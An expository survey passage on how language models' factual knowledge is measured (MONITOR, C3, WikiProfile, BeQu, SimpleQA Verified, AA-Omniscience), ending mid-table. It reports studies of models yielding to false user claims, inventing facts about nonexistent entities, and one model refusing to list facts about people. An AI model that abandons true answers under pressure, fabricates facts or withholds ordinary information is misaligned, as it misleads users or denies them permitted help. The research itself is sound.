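For Vicuna-7b, PFD is 0.928 − 0.849 = 0.079 and IRD is 0.928 − 0.622 = 0.306. The score for this one fact is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.33\,(0.079^2 + 0.306^2 + 0.079 \times 0.306)}}{0.928} \approx 0.22$$

BLOOMZ-3b has a PFD of 0.234 and an IRD of 0.350, which gives a score of about 0.38. MONITOR therefore rates Vicuna-7b as more reliable, although both models are 100% accurate on these prompts. Across all the facts about official languages, the two models' average accuracies are nearly equal, at 51.4% and 51.2%, but Vicuna-7b again has the lower MONITOR score, 0.432 compared with 0.570 for BLOOMZ-3b.

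The example is also flawed because Haiti has two official languages, French and Haitian Creole. A model that has learned both may divide its probability between them when the prompt contains no hint, and move most of it to French when the prompt starts with "French". MONITOR would score that shift as unreliability. KaRR adds up the probabilities of an answer's aliases, but that wouldn't help, since Creole is a different correct answer and not an alias for French.

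### The test corpus and the cost

To compute MONITOR on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built the Factual Knowledge Test Corpus (FKTC). It has 210,171 prompts for 16,167 T-REx triples in 20 relations, such as birthplace, employer and official language. GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, and the researchers kept only paraphrases whose wording differed enough, then checked them by hand. The corpus has 13 prompts per triple, which fits seven wordings, one prompt with the correct answer and five with misleading ones.

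The misleading words are other answers to the same relation. If a relation allows several correct answers, as "languages spoken" does, a misleading word might also be correct.

Wang and colleagues argue that MONITOR takes little compute. Measuring accuracy for every combination of R wordings and M misleading words takes R × M prompts per fact, while MONITOR takes R + 1 + M. With seven wordings and five misleading words, MONITOR takes 13 prompts instead of 35. When LLaMa-30b-instruct was tested on facts about the languages people speak or write, MONITOR took 14.4 GPU hours and the full accuracy test took 42.7.

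However, MONITOR takes less computation because it tests fewer prompts, not because it uses probabilities. Computing accuracy on the same 13 prompts would take about as much computation. Only the full test shows whether a misleading word does more harm with some wordings than with others. MONITOR's formula includes an "interaction" term, but this is the product of two separate averages, PFD and IRD, so it contains no information about specific combinations of wordings and misleading words.

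### Low probabilities with good scores

The table uses five hypothetical models to show which behavior scores highly under the formula. It gives the probability each model assigns to the correct answer under each kind of prompt, for a single fact with a one-token answer.

| Model | Correct answer in prompt | Reworded question | Misleading word | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
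| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Models A and B both get a perfect score of 0 because their probabilities never change. But model B may be wrong every time, for example if it always gives an incorrect answer a probability of 0.60. Dividing by the primary anchor can't correct this, since the score stays 0.

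No real model is perfectly steady, so the division does penalise low anchors to some extent, but it may not penalise them enough. OPT-2b7, an older model from Meta, had the lowest average anchor of the 12 models, 0.360, and an average accuracy of 25.6%. Flan-UL2 had an anchor of 0.711 and an accuracy of 32.7%, yet OPT-2b7 had the better MONITOR score, 0.637 against 0.684.

Models C and D behave identically unless the prompt contains the answer. Model C scores worse only because it is better at repeating an answer from the prompt. The primary anchor therefore measures copying as well as knowledge. A model could get a high anchor for an invented village if the prompt named a country first.

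Model E gives the correct answer a higher probability without help than with it, even after a misleading word. MONITOR uses absolute distances, so it counts this improvement as a loss and gives Model E the same score as a model whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0. This could affect WizardLM-13b, which did much worse on the country questions when they contained the answer.

The choice of facts may also distort the comparison. According to a footnote in their preprint, Wang and colleagues left out a fact when none of the prompts worked. If they applied this rule to each model separately, weaker models were tested on easier sets of facts. On the country questions, Vicuna-7b gave the correct answer 99.67% of the time when the prompt contained it, so the rule could remove almost none of its facts. Flan-T5-XXL did so only 42.53% of the time, so the rule could remove up to 57% of its facts, all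 of which it had failed in every condition.

### Knowledge and obedience

IRD doesn't show why the correct answer's probability falls after a misleading word. The model may know the fact only weakly, or it may know the fact well and still follow the prompt.

Some contexts call for false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of a set of factual questions correctly with no context. Its accuracy fell to 11.8% in a context about "opposite day", a game in which people say the opposite of what they mean, but was still 95.0% after a conversation about chakras. A score based on the change in the model's answers would count the facts as unreliably known, even though the model had not lost them.

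In other cases, the system is meant to follow the context, as in the many applications that give a model a retrieved document to answer from. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models in this setting with passages that contained a false answer. Of the 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the false answer from the passage, 36.2% were wrong in another way, and 4.3% were correct. A model that ignored every passage would avoid being misled, but it would be useless for answering questions about documents.

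IRD has the same difficulty with facts that a model doesn't know. It can be low only if the correct and the misleading word have similar effects, so to get a low IRD, a model would have to ignore the correct word as well as the misleading one.

One partial remedy is to test only facts that the model already answers correctly. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) does this with its "stubborn rate", the share of correct answers that a model keeps after it reads conflicting evidence. This method excludes facts the model doesn't know, but it doesn't distinguish weak knowledge from strong.

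De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, go further by measuring both causes. They give a model a question with a true answer a and a false answer b, and compute its preference for the true one:

$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

The value of S under a neutral prompt, S₀, is the *truth margin*. Researchers then add a claim in favour of the false answer and compute the new value, Sₜ. The change, Sₜ − S₀, measures how strongly the claim affects the model. The model switches to the false answer only if the claim lowers S by more than the truth margin.

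For example, suppose one model gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 and the false one 0.05, while another gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Their truth margins are 2.94 and 0.41, using natural logarithms. If a false claim lowers S by 1 in both, the first model's probability for the true answer falls from 0.95 to 0.87 and the second's from 0.60 to 0.36. Only the second model switches to the false answer. Its probability for the true answer also falls about three times as far, so a measure like IRD would make it look much more suggestible, although S fell by the same amount in both models.

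De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The models switched answers in 55% of cases when a false claim was attributed to an expert, and in 17% when the same claim came from a "very unsure" user. Telling the model that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, had almost no effect. So the result of a test with misleading context depends heavily on how the context presents the false answer. MONITOR uses a bare word such as "Irish", which is one kind of misleading context and not a very natural one.

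Training models to follow instructions reduced switching on the same questions from 23.3% to 16.3%, mainly because it increased the truth margin. Adjusting for the larger range of margins in the trained models left no clear change in how strongly false claims affected the models. The benefit was uneven, and some small models became much easier to mislead.

Models that know equally many facts can differ greatly in how many they keep under pressure. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss one factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs they instructed one or three of the copies to argue for a false answer. When no copy was instructed to do so, 0.6% of the copies gave the false answer when asked privately at the end. When one copy was, 44.8% of the others gave it. Two of the models initially knew the same 85% of the facts, but one gave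 up 25% of them and the other gave up 80%.

### Answers in a neutral context

Adding context that contains no hint is another way to avoid confusing what a model knows with its tendency to follow the context. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) puts a sentence on the same general topic before a question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. If the model knows the answer, such a sentence should make no difference.

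They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with different added sentences. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), compares the two sets:

$$\text{C3} = 1 - D\left(P(Y \mid x),\; P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\right)$$

The first distribution contains the answers Y to the original question x, and the second contains the answers with the added sentences. D is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, so a C3 of 1 means that the added sentences didn't change the distribution. The method doesn't require output probabilities or the correct answer. Wu and colleagues checked whether the sentences were neutral by comparing the number of correct answers with and without them on a set of statistics questions. Across 26 models, the sentences didn't consistently raise or lower this number.

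Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and another ten models on only the statistics questions. They used AUROC to measure how well C3 separates correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares C3 with agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement among paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence.

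| Benchmark | C3 | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| FActScore (longer factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 is ahead on all four benchmarks, but on the two factual ones its lead over repeating the question is only 0.015 to 0.031. On SimpleQA, its scores also matched the share of correct answers more closely, with an average error of 0.166 compared with 0.393 for repeating the question. That difference may be less meaningful than it seems, because most of the models did badly on SimpleQA, so any method that gives lower scores overall will look better calibrated there.

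Like MONITOR, C3 can give a good score to a model that is unsure of the answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a date with "1998" half the time and "2001" the other half, both with and without the added sentences. The two distributions are identical, so C3 is 1. Chance differences between two sets of 30 answers would lower the score a little, but not enough to show that the model is unsure.

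Like ParaRel's consistency score, C3 can be high when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Wu and colleagues found questions where this happened on several benchmarks, with a noticeable cluster among the statistics questions.

### Answers after a false correction

MONITOR and C3 measure how context affects a single answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tests whether a model that accepts a false claim during a conversation later returns to the correct answer or repeats the error.

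The researchers started with 1,500 factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then argued for a plausible wrong answer in up to four steps: a contradiction, a confident assertion, further insistence and an appeal to authority. When the model first adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation. They then asked for the fact again in separate tests, some continuing that conversation and others starting a new one.

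The table shows four of the eight locally run models. The last two columns give the share of adopted errors after which the model answered correctly again.

| Model | Facts correct in both wordings | Adopted the wrong answer | Correct in the same conversation | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
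| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B switched to wrong answers under pressure about equally often. But the R1 model always returned to the correct answer in the same conversation, while the Llama model usually didn't. A test that stopped at the first wrong answer would rate them as almost equally unreliable. The high scores in new conversations also show that the models could still produce most of the facts they had previously replaced with wrong answers.

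The questions in the same and new conversations were worded differently, so the contrast isn't due to the history alone. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison that kept the final question the same and varied the history. On 46 facts for which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a wrong answer, it answered 16 correctly with the full history and 42 correctly when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in this comparison showed no reliable difference. An earlier run of the full-history condition with Llama produced only 7 correct answers, so the absolute numbers also depend on technical details.

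The wording of the contradiction also affected how often models adopted errors. Dutta and colleagues wrote 12 alternatives to their standard one-step contradiction and tested them on three models. The alternatives lowered the rate of adopted errors by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the effect of individual alternatives ranged from a 22-point decrease to an 8-point increase. Testing with one misleading prompt is therefore as unrepresentative as testing with one question template.

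Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, used probabilities to measure how much a false claim still influences a model after the user withdraws it. The score is the probability of the wrong answer after the withdrawal minus its probability in a conversation where nobody made the claim. Unlike MONITOR, this method uses an ordinary question as the baseline, so copying the correct answer doesn't affect the score.

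Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, 14 combinations in all. In one case, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answers to a set of difficult exam questions an average probability of 0.091 without pressure and 0.915 under pressure from the user's false claims. When the user then asked it to ignore those claims, the probability was still 0.750, which is 0.659 higher than without pressure. Asking the model to start afresh, retracting the claim or adding a system instruction each restored normal behaviour in only two combinations. Removing the false claims from the conversation restored it in all 14.

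Adding trusted evidence for the correct answer also raised average accuracy, from 36.8% to 92.9%, while the false claims remained. However, Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmark's own answers, so, as with MONITOR's primary anchor, the result partly measures whether a model can use an answer from its prompt.

Most of these models are small. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger ones through online services. After adopting an error, those models returned to the correct answer in the same conversation in 79 of 87 cases. Larger models can still be misled, though. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) added a false detail to questions about recent news. Four leading chatbots had answered 88 to 96% of ordinary news questions correctly, but with the false details Grok 4 scored 70.0% and GPT-5 scored 19.0%. These questions test how a chatbot handles a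 false premise about current events, so the scores are weak evidence about the facts stored in the model.

Making a model resist false context can also make it reject true corrections. When a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues had it answer the question again in two new conversations and accepted the result only if the two answers agreed. Among 200 false corrections, this reduced persistent errors from two to none. But among 200 true corrections, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to none, because the new conversations left out the user's correction.

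## Testing models that return only text

KaRR and MONITOR both depend on the probability a model gives to a specific answer, and KaRR also uses the probability of the prompt's own text. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, which return text without these probabilities. Even a list of the few most probable tokens at each step wouldn't be enough, because the correct answer may not be on it.

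Models that "think" create another problem, because they write intermediate text before they answer. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then an average over every text t that the model might write first:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, t)$$

Nobody can add up all these possible texts, even with full access to the model. Researchers can instead ask the same question several times and count the correct answers.

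### Counting correct answers

If c of n responses are correct, the estimated probability of a correct response is c/n. When the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With eight responses, the standard error is 0.18 if the probability of a correct response is 0.5, and 0.11 if it is 0.9. A single fact's score is therefore rough. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time has a 19% chance of getting four or fewer of eight responses right.

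Most of this error averages out over many facts. Calderon and colleagues use eight responses per question. They resampled their data and found that the share of facts with mostly correct responses to a given question was stable to within about half a percentage point.

Sampling also avoids some problems of probability scores. A grader can accept both "playwright" and "dramatist", so researchers don't need to add up the probabilities of aliases or correct for answer length. But a small sample provides little information about unlikely answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.002, like fact C in the KaRR example, it has a 1.6% chance of producing that answer at least once in eight attempts.

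When researchers don't know the correct answer, they sometimes measure how often a model's responses agree. This works poorly for questions with several correct answers, as Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. In their example, 18 of 20 responses name a correct headache drug, but some say acetaminophen and others ibuprofen. On their 12,000 test questions, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

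### Ten prompts for each fact

Calderon and colleagues' test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the prompts and used web search to discard questions with more than one answer. The researchers then checked the 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43.

Each fact has ten prompts. The table describes the prompts for one example, the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

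| Prompts | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 completion | The article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name | Encoding |
| 1 question in context | The same opening, with a question in place of the unfinished sentence | Encoding |
| 2 direct questions | A question about who the bassist was, without the article | Knowledge |
| 2 reversed questions | A question about which band Paterson formed, without the article | Knowledge |
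| 4 multiple-choice questions | The direct and reversed questions with four options each | Recognition |

There are two direct questions and two reversed ones. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's phrasing and the other is more conversational.

Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses. In a sample of 4,160, its grades matched those of GPT-5 98.2% of the time. A prompt's score is the share of correct responses among those graded either correct or incorrect:

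$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

This leaves out partly correct answers and refusals, so a model that answers correctly once and declines seven times gets a perfect score. Calderon and colleagues report that such responses are rare.

A model passes a prompt if its score is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two encoding prompts, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues test encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks could work out a fact that it hasn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. Testing 13 models produced about 4.5 million responses.

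### Facts that models store but don't produce

The table divides the facts that five of the models encode into three groups. The figures are percentages of all facts, excluding a few that the graders could not score.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
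| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%. The larger Gemma model encodes far more facts than the smaller one, but the share that it encodes and doesn't know is slightly higher. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, is now the main obstacle for leading models. They also suggest that some of the hidden knowledge in models' internal states may be facts that a different prompt would bring out.

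Rare facts seem especially hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. Earlier researchers called this pattern the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that a model had learned the connection in only one direction. But in WikiProfile, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones when the model chose from four options. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble producing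 the answer.

The multiple-choice result is limited evidence of knowledge, because a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the fact. For example, one of the four options in the reversed question about Paterson is Friends Again, which appears in the question as a different band.

### What thinking adds

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not otherwise know. GPT-5 recovered 64% of these facts, or 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points. The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

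A question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?" requires no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help a model answer it. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at a club called the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored fact, perhaps by first writing down related details.

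More varied answers can't be the main explanation for the models trained to think, because more variety would have made consistently correct answers less common. Thinking also increased the share of questions that these models answered correctly almost every time. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, produced at least one correct answer more often but consistently correct answers less often, as would be expected if their answers had become more varied.

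To separate retrieval from inference, Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that the models didn't encode. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of these, which supports the retrieval explanation. However, a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

Chance also explains some of the recovery. If a model answers each of the four questions correctly 70% of the time, it passes all four in 42% of tests. A second test without thinking would therefore "recover" 42% of such facts that failed the first. Facts that a model doesn't encode are usually further from the threshold, so chance, like thinking, would recover fewer of them. The study counts facts that became known with thinking but doesn't subtract those that stopped being known. Repeating the test without thinking would show how much of the 40–65% is due to chance.

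### How the rules affect the gap

The large gap between encoding and knowing depends partly on the "one of two" and "all four" rules. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing every prompt, with or without the Wikipedia text. The two shares are then:

$$\text{encoded} = 1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad \text{known} = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

The rules alone produce a gap of 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's, even though the Wikipedia text makes no difference to this imaginary model. A real model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another, which makes the effect of the rules smaller. If a model always passed or failed all six prompts together, the rules would create no gap.

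Sampling error adds to the effect. The next table shows how often a model would pass if it gave eight gradable responses to each prompt and each response had the same probability of being correct, whatever the prompt.

| Probability of a correct response | Passes one prompt | Passes at least one of two | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 84% | 12% |
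| 0.7 | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 98% |

At 0.7, the model is above the threshold on every prompt, so with unlimited samples it would always count as both encoding and knowing the fact. With eight samples, it passes the encoding test 96% of the time and the knowledge test 42% of the time. The limited sample size has little effect for facts that a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

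None of the checks in the paper's appendices applies the same rule to encoding and knowledge. When Calderon and colleagues tried thresholds other than 0.5, they changed the threshold for both together. They also found no significant difference between the pass rates for Wikipedia-like and conversational wordings. But a model can pass equally often on both wordings and still fail on different facts with each, and all of those facts would count as unknown.

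The paper's results for direct questions alone come closest to a fairer comparison. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17.1% of the facts it encoded, and at least one of all four questions for about 35%, so adding the reversed questions roughly doubles the failure rate. The average failure rate on a single direct question must be between 8.6% and 17.1%, depending on how often the two wordings fail together. GPT-5 therefore still fails to recall some encoded facts when asked one ordinary question, but at a much lower rate than the headline figure.

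The result for rare facts has the same weakness. If a model independently passed each prompt 96% of the time for popular facts and 90% for rare ones, it would count as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 99% of the rare ones, but as knowing 85% and 66%. A six-point difference on each prompt would look like almost equal storage and very unequal recall. The comparison between direct and reversed questions doesn't have this problem, because both kinds require a model to pass two questions.

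A better test of recall would compare answers to the question when it follows the Wikipedia text with answers to the same question on its own. Calderon and colleagues already have the responses for this comparison, which would need only one prompt for each condition.

### Letting the model choose the facts

WikiProfile covers only the facts its designers selected. Giordano and Razniewski's open-ended benchmark, BeQu (short for "Beyond Questions"), instead has a model list facts about an entity as triples. They collected 10,000 entities from Wikipedia. For each, they gathered the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, then had a language model extract reference triples from the article and from short excerpts of the web documents.

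A second language model then judges the results for precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the tested model's triples that the documents support, and *recall* is the share of reference triples that follow from the tested model's list. WikiProfile uses "recall" differently, to mean the ability to produce a stored fact. If a model lists 25 triples about an entity and the documents support 20 of them, its precision is 80%. If 22 of 110 reference triples follow from that list, its recall is 20%.

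In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the entities. The table shows the results for five of the models as percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 |

No model's recall exceeded 35%, so the models left out most of the reference facts. They may have known more than they listed, since the prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and only five or ten for less popular ones, while the references average 110 triples per entity. When the prompt suggested larger numbers, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and then levelled off.

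Results also depend on how willing a model is to answer. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect its safety training makes it reluctant to discuss individuals. In a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 had one of the lowest combined scores for precision and recall, although it encoded 95% of the facts in WikiProfile.

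More reasoning had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, going from low to high effort raised recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowered precision from 85.3% to 76.9%, mainly because the model listed twice as many triples. These results are compatible with the gains from thinking in WikiProfile, because Giordano and Razniewski compared low, medium and high effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking.

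The scores also depend on the documents and the judge. Twenty documents contain on average only 41% of the information in 200, so a larger collection would change both measures. The judge agreed with human ratings on 84 of 100 precision judgments and 75 of 100 recall judgments. Giordano and Razniewski also submitted the reference triples as if a model had written them. Precision was 91.5% for the triples from Wikipedia and 56.2% for those from the web, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

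Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes many false statements, because claims that the documents neither support nor contradict can also lower it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole encyclopedia articles and checked individual claims from them. For GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle the other 30.5%. On these figures, precision would be 68% by BeQu's definition and about 98% by Saeed and Razniewski's, which leaves out unsettled claims.

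A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), concludes that models fail mainly by leaving facts out rather than by stating false ones. BeQu's recall figures support this better than the unsettled claims do, because the model did state those claims. But a model is sometimes right to say nothing. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 listed "facts" for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

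### Current short-answer tests

Most public comparisons of models' factual knowledge still use fixed questions with short answers. An influential example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and reports that GPT-4o scored less than 40% on them.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. To create *SimpleQA Verified*, they reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their content, balanced the topics, and resolved conflicts between sources. Where they had a choice, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.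 The scores therefore describe performance on hard questions, and the selection disadvantages those three models.

SimpleQA Verified combines two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct overall} \times \text{correct if attempted}}{\text{correct overall} + \text{correct if attempted}}$$

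A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 25 is right on 60% of all questions and 80% of those it attempts, which gives an F1 of 69%. If it guessed on the other 25 and got them all wrong, its F1 would fall to 60%.

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, at 55.6%. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported an accuracy (the share of correct answers) of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

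The instructions given with a question can change the results a great deal. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version of the test, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when they came without instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction that called the test a guessing game and asked for a best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores make it easier to compare what models know, but they no longer show whether a model can recognise when it doesn't know something.

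Google's FACTS Parametric has a similar format. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the benchmark's questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer. As with WikiProfile, the facts were therefore probably in the models' training data.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives more weight to declining when unsure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched. An update in October 2026 removed the questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net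 score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct.

These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or partially answered another 9%. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12 out of 21, or 57%. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

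These tests generally ask for each fact in only one wording, which is enough to compare models' average accuracy but not to show which facts a model knows reliably. Suppose a model scores 79% on both a set of questions and a reworded version. The share of facts it gets right in both wordings could be anywhere from 58%, if it fails on entirely different facts each time, to 79%, if it fails on the same ones. A score from one wording also doesn't show whether the model could answer the reversed question, or whether it has stored a fact it got wrong and would produce it with more context.

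## Checking the scores against human ratings and accuracy

KaRR and MONITOR each turn a set of probabilities into a number, but you can't tell from the formula alone whether that number measures reliable knowledge. One kind of evidence is agreement with an independent judgement, such as people's ratings of the model's answers. A good score should also stay about the same when one template replaces another with the same meaning, and it should be low for false facts. The most useful test is whether poor scores predict which facts the model later gets wrong, in wordings that weren't used to compute the score.

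None of these checks is enough alone. For example, a method that labels every fact unknown is perfectly stable and never accepts a false fact.

### Human ratings of GPT2-XL

Dong and colleagues compared KaRR with human ratings of GPT2-XL's answers on 410 facts from LAMA's 41 relations. Three volunteers each wrote three prompts per fact, and three others rated the answers. That would make 3,690 prompts, but the paper reports 4,140, or about ten per fact, and doesn't explain the difference.

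The writers revised each prompt until GPT2-XL mostly gave the right type of answer, whether or not it was correct. For example, they rejected "The capital city of China is" because the model continued it with phrases such as "home to", and accepted "The capital city of China is called" because the model continued it with city names. For some prompts, the model had to supply the subject or the relation instead of the object, as in "Hawaii is Obama's".

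Raters scored an answer 1 if it contained a correct name and nothing false, and 0 if it contained no correct name. A fact's human score is the average over its prompts and raters. This is a sensible way to test whether GPT2-XL holds a fact, but it tends to overstate reliability because ordinary users don't tailor their wording to the model.

The raters often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater marked 15% of answers as correct, chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, and a kappa of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on about 85%, which is low for such a mechanical task. The rules didn't cover answers that contained both a correct and a false name, which may explain some of the disagreement. Averaging over ten prompts removes part of this noise. The rest probably lowers the measured agreement for every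 method, so KaRR may match a fact's true status somewhat better than it matches the ratings.

### Kendall's tau

To compare the scores with the ratings, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same items. For every pair of facts, we check whether the fact with the higher KaRR also has the higher human score. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n facts, then:

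$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four facts have human scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and KaRR values of 40, 12, 25 and 5. Only the middle two facts are ordered differently, so five of the six pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The table shows the results for KaRR and four simpler methods. "Recall" is the share of unreliably known facts (those with a human score below 0.5) that a method identified. The last column is a rough estimate of how many independent facts would produce the reported p-value.

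| Method | Tau | Recall | Reported p-value | Implied number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 0.17 | 83.25% | 0.10 | 45 |
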